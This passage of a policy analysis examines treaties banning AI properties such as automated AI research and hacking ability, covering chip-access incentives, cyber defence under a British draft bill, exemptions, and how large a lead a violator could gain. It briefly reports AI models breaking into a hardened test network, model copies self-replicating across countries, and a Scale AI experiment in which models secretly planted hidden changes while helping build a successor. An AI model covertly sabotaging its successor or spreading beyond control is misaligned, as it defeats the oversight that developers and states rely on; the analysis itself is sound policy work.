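*A Narrow Path* relies heavily on states seeing the danger for themselves. Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who examined the plan for weaknesses in a research competition in June 2025, concluded that it needs more incentives for states to sign its treaty. The competition's reviewer also criticized the lack of incentives, according to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. A short competition entry has little authority by itself, but the objection follows from the inequality. A state that puts *p* at 25% gets what it wants from the plan if others comply, while one that puts it at 2% gives up a large gain to remove a danger it barely believes in.

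The most developed answer is to offer access to computer chips in exchange for accepting the ban. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. The Institute for Law & AI essay proposes that the United States give China access to the world's supply of chips on equal terms if China agrees to ban recursive self-improvement.

The essay mainly argues that China could not sensibly accept a ban on automated research while the chip restrictions remained. A country with few chips can still catch up by finding better algorithms, and automated research is a promising way to find them. If China gave up automated research while the United States kept its advantage in chips, China would lose its only route to parity, so it would do better to refuse the deal and compete.

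The essay directly criticises Amodei's plan, which it summarises as two policies pursued at once. Amodei would tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. He would also offer China an agreement that included a speed limit on self-improvement. The essay accepts that restrictions are useful before a deal, because lifting them can be offered in negotiations, but it objects to keeping them permanently.

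The offer might work because lifting chip controls would reduce the penalty needed to deter China, and the threat of losing access to chips again would be a serious penalty. Suppose the controls raise the value of automated research to China from 50 to 80, because China has no other way to catch up, and *pL* is 20. The expected penalty, *ds*, would then have to exceed 60. If the United States lifted the controls, *ds* would have to exceed only 30. If losing access again were a penalty of 80, a 50% chance of detection would make *ds* 40, which is enough. A 30% chance would make it 24, and the deal would fail.

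The proposal still depends on detecting forbidden research, which is the hardest part of the monitoring. China would keep any chips that had already arrived, so the United States could threaten to withhold only future supplies. Extra chips might also make automated research more productive and push *b* back up. The United States would also give up a lead that its government regards as essential. The proposal's proponents expect strong resistance, but point out that American and Soviet negotiators reached their nuclear agreements by accepting rough equality. The failure of START II, which would have burdened the two sides very unequally, supports this point.

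American policy was moving the other way in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own. Access to American chips will be worth less as a reward if China can soon supply itself, but for now it still seems to be worth something. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, an economist said it was very important for China to stop the "spiral" of export controls.

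Ordinary trade terms would be easier to offer, and the two governments already hold the AI talks within their economic negotiations. But the tariff cuts under discussion cover only about $30 billion of imports in each direction, so a cut of ten percentage points would save each side roughly $3 billion a year. That is unlikely to change a government's mind about a technology it expects to decide the balance of power. Tariff cuts might help with a ban that requires states to give up little, such as one on breakouts, since they would need only a small reason to sign.

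Countries without frontier companies need a different incentive. They have little automated research to give up, but their cooperation would still matter because they could host computers for someone avoiding the ban. The leaders' call of September addressed their main concern by promising not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and by asking for scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed it. A treaty could go further by guaranteeing its members access to the lawful systems that frontier companies build, and withdrawing that access from a country that sheltered a forbidden project.

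## Defending against a violator while keeping the ban

A rival could sign a property ban, break it in secret and use the forbidden system against a state that complied. Export controls might punish the rival, but they would not protect a hospital whose network was under attack. The state would need good defences, and it may have given up some of the best ones by complying with the ban.

Hacking is the hardest case because defenders and intruders both need to find a network's weak points.

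### What defenders could still use

The cost to defenders depends on which property the ban covers.

| What the ban covers | What defenders keep | What defenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Any existing model, and better ones that people develop | The speed at which AI could improve their tools |
| The ability to hack | Network monitoring, and tools too narrow to break in by themselves | Models that test a network by attacking it |
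| The act of entering other people's computers | Any model, including one that attacks the defender's own network | Counterattacks on an intruder's computers |
| Operation without human approval | Any model that waits for a person | Responses when nobody is free to approve them |
| Unbounded systems | Firewalls and other programs with predictable limits | Every frontier model |

Ordinary security work stays lawful under all five bans. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to disconnect services from the internet if they don't need it, fix vulnerabilities within hours, watch for intruders and practise restoring their systems. Such measures would stop many attacks by AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than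 defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the cases where AI models reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, they used basic methods such as exposed login details.

Finding vulnerabilities under human direction is harder to classify. An engineer might choose which program to examine, ask a model for possible flaws and decide which ones to test. This work is lawful if the ban covers only intrusion or unsupervised operation. If the ban covers the ability to hack, whether the work is lawful depends on what the model could do without the engineer.

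### What the British draft would cost a defender

Under ControlAI's draft, a model has the cyberattack skill if it can break into systems with only nominal human involvement. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to probe its own network, while an engineer checks every step. The model still has the skill despite the hospital's authorisation and the engineer's supervision, because it could break into another organisation's network without help.

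The hospital could keep using it. The draft prohibits operating a system only if it is superintelligent. For other systems, it restricts improvements to the skill. British developers could therefore supply today's defensive models but not much better ones. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a security adviser who said AISI believed offensive ability was doubling every four months. If ability here means the length of the tasks models can complete, an attacker's model would handle tasks eight times as long after a year, while the defender's would not have improved. AISI measures this on a narrow set of tests, so the gap in real attacks could be smaller.

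For a while, British defenders could avoid the problem by buying American models, since the draft doesn't cover work done wholly abroad. But the draft requires the government to seek a worldwide ban. If the government succeeded, law-abiding suppliers everywhere would stop improving the skill, and only a violator would have the better model.

The Home Secretary could also restrict the use of an existing model if its hacking ability threatened national security. The Home Secretary would have to consider whether the order was proportionate, but the models most useful to defenders would be the most likely to be restricted.

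Because the prohibitions bind the Crown, government defenders would face the same limit on improvement. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that will find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Running existing models for this would be lawful, but giving the agents better tools might not be if the change was "designed to produce a material improvement" in their ability to break in. The engineers could concentrate on writing and testing repairs, but agents that find flaws faster would also be more useful to an attacker.

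More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They would have to reconcile the bill with the government's defence plans. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the latest budget provides another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

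The draft would require the government to prepare for a foreign violator. Within six months of the Act becoming law, the government would need plans for coordinating the armed forces, intelligence services and police, and for keeping essential services running. It would have to rehearse these plans every six months. But the draft doesn't let ministers suspend the ban to build a better defensive system, so they would have to ask Parliament to change the law during the crisis.

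### Whether defence needs machine speed

AISI's latest results show how capable an attacker's system could be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted route in. The models began with a connection to the network but no account on its main systems, and had to recover an administrator's scrambled password from the research department. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks.

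GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the model once needed just over five hours to complete a test that had taken five months to build. Even at that speed, a security team that noticed the attack in the first hour would have had about four hours to respond. The low price may be a bigger problem than the speed. An attacker could pay for a thousand attacks with $168,000, and a national agency trying to help the victims would have to deal with all of them, even if each victim faced only one.

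AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better tools or a larger budget could improve them. But no security team was watching the network, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. Haigh said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The test is therefore strong evidence about the models' skill but weak evidence about how often they would defeat a well-defended organisation.

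Real attacks seem to be increasing. In September, according to Martin, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Some of the increase in reports may come from victims paying more attention to AI. Burnham also said AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, though Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the authorities had not identified the attacker.

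Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, whatever the law allows. Automated tools work well when success is easy to check, and an attacker can easily tell whether an exploit worked. Defenders often can't tell so easily whether an action worked, and their mistakes affect live systems. A bad patch can disconnect a company's staff just as an attack can. He therefore wants a person to consider each action and take responsibility for it, and warns organisations not to rely on autonomous defence yet.

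If Chismon is right, requiring human approval would put defenders at little disadvantage today because careful organisations already need it. The disadvantage would grow if the NCSC's research made autonomous defence safe. AISI also thinks a person steering the agent could have improved its results on Zero Energy, so human direction need not make a defensive system less capable, even if it slows the system down.

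Machine-speed defense is easier to justify when an attack spreads by itself. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, expects many hacking incidents in 2027 and warns that some could involve self-replicating programs, IBTimes UK reports. In the demonstration described earlier, a model's copies spread through four countries in under three hours. People could still decide in advance what a defensive system may do in such a case.

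The NCSC's framework for automated actions could help determine which ones need approval. Its criteria are an action's reach, impact, predictability and reversibility, and how critical the affected system is. Under a rule based on these criteria, an agent could disconnect a single laptop immediately, because staff can reconnect it in minutes, but would need approval before making a firewall change that might cut off a hospital.

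Developers can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic first made Claude Mythos available to selected technology companies under Project Glasswing, after claims that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. A small water company without access would benefit only once its suppliers repaired their software and it installed the repairs. After that, a violator couldn't use those flaws against it. States planning to ban AI systems that can hack could let defenders use the strongest models to repair critical software before the ban took effect. The repairs would remain, although new software would bring new flaws.

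### What an exemption for defence would do

The simplest exemption would allow anyone to improve a model's hacking skill for defensive purposes. Training for defence is much the same as training for attack, so almost any developer could claim the exemption, and prosecutors would have to disprove the claim. The British draft avoids this by not allowing good intentions as a legal defence.

Exempting only the government would let fewer people abuse the rule, but rivals would find the exemption hard to accept. A secret defensive programme would look the same from abroad as an offensive one, and an intelligence service might use the same model for defence and offence. The Soviet Union used peaceful research as similar cover for its biological weapons programme. Each government might also exempt its own programme because it expected the others to do so.

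A comment on *international treaty for global compute caps* also objects to Miotti's earlier idea of exempting a multinational consortium. It argues that if nobody knows how to build a system safely, the danger is the same whether OpenAI, the American military or an international organisation builds it. This is a good argument against exemptions for superintelligence. The argument is weaker for a hacking model that people can control, because the harm then depends largely on who uses it.

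A narrower exemption could let licensed defenders train models to find and repair flaws but not to write exploits. Anthropic's results with Claude Opus 5 suggest that developers can partly separate the two skills. The licence could require strict containment and inspections by other treaty members. Members could also run a joint laboratory and share its repairs without sharing the model. Intelligence services might object, because every repair could close a route they use for spying.

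An exemption with these limits would leave defenders with weaker tools than a violator's. Removing the limits would give defenders equal tools, but the ban would then do little to stop states from building the systems it was meant to prevent.

### How large a lead a violator could gain

A violator that automates AI research gains time on everyone else. Suppose its research runs *k* times as fast as a compliant state's, and the violation lasts *T* months before other states detect and stop it. The violator does *kT* months of work while the compliant state does *T*, so it gains

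(*k* − 1)*T* months.

If a six-month lead is the most that other states can tolerate, they have to stop the violation within 6/(*k* − 1) months.

| Research speed, *k* | Lead gained in 6 months | Time until the lead reaches 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.8 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 24 months | About 6 weeks |

Annual inspections would be frequent enough at a *k* of 1.3 but far too infrequent at 5. The time also has to include the diplomatic argument after the discovery, because the violator's lead keeps growing until the research stops. If that argument lasted five years, as it did over the INF Treaty, a violator with a *k* of 2 would gain a five-year lead.

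Nobody knows what *k* would be. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, is relative to the company's own past, not to a state that obeys a ban. A hidden project might be slower because it has fewer chips, or faster because no rule requires it to wait for people. AISI told the government that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress.

The speed may also change during the violation. If research ran at twice the normal speed for three months and four times for the next three, the lead would be 12 months. Inspectors who assumed that the speed stayed at twice normal would expect only six.

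The compliant state's own rules also affect *k*. Suppose a violator works three times as fast as people without AI. If the compliant state allows AI assistants that make its researchers 1.5 times as fast, *k* is 2, and six months of cheating gives the violator a six-month lead. If it forbids the assistants, *k* is 3 and the lead doubles to 12 months. A looser ban therefore makes cheating less rewarding, but it also lets AI advance faster in every country that obeys it.

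A violator may not be able to use its whole lead safely. Clark, in his newsletter *Import AI*, describes a Scale AI experiment in which researchers instructed models to help develop a successor while secretly trying to complete a harmful side task. The models installed a hidden change in 135 of 374 attempts (36%). The result does not show how often models would try this unprompted, but a state that rushed its research could miss similar faults in its own systems. The compliant state could not rely on this for protection, since a faulty system might still be dangerous to others.

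Ending the violation would not remove the lead, because the violator would keep what it had learned and might have hidden copies of its models. But a state that starts eight months behind would need eight months at a *k* of 2 to catch up, so early detection could stop it before it gained any advantage.

### Whether property bans need a compute limit

One defense is to slow cheating by limiting the computing power available for it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need to restrict both training new models and running existing ones, partly to prevent uncontrolled automated research. They may also need to restrict better algorithms.

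If chip controls kept a secret project's *k* at 1.3 instead of 5, other states would have 20 months, rather than about six weeks, to stop it before its lead reached six months. A violator might also save computation by starting from an existing model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* therefore limits further training of a finished model to 10^23 operations, a tenth of its limit for training a new one.

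Aguirre's example in *Keep the Future Human* also limits running AI to 10^20 operations per second. That would allow 100,000 chips each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, enough to run a great many research agents. In the same example, the United States warns other countries that it may lift its own pause if they don't join. The threat might deter some violations, but if it failed, the United States would resume development behind the violator and the ban would be over.

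A property ban could help cover what a compute limit misses. Clark reports that Chinese researchers have built a test of how well AI systems can speed up software for Huawei's chips. Faster software gets more work out of the same chips, which weakens a limit based on the number of chips. He also describes an experiment in which AI agents built and improved models on small budgets. The best system gained an average of 45.4 points with $10 per task and 58.8 points with $200, so a twentieth of the money produced about three-quarters of the improvement. These tasks were much smaller than building a frontier model, but the results suggest that a limit on large training runs would still allow a lot of useful automated research.

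The counter-reply is that a compute limit gives up the main advantage claimed for property bans, that they leave most AI development alone. A company could not train a large medical model above the limit even if the model had none of the forbidden properties. Rivals would then have the same reason to refuse as with any general limit, and states willing to accept such a limit might see little need for the property ban.

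How much of the advantage disappears depends on the limit. A high limit would affect only a few companies, but would leave a violator more room to cheat. States could instead limit only the computing power used for AI research, but inspectors would then have to distinguish research from other work, which counting chips was supposed to make unnecessary. Recording where the chips are, without capping their use, would preserve more of the advantage. It could shorten *T* by helping inspectors find a secret project, though it would not slow research in a declared facility.

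Neither of the 2026 bills provides a lasting compute limit, since the British draft sets no cap and the American pause is temporary.
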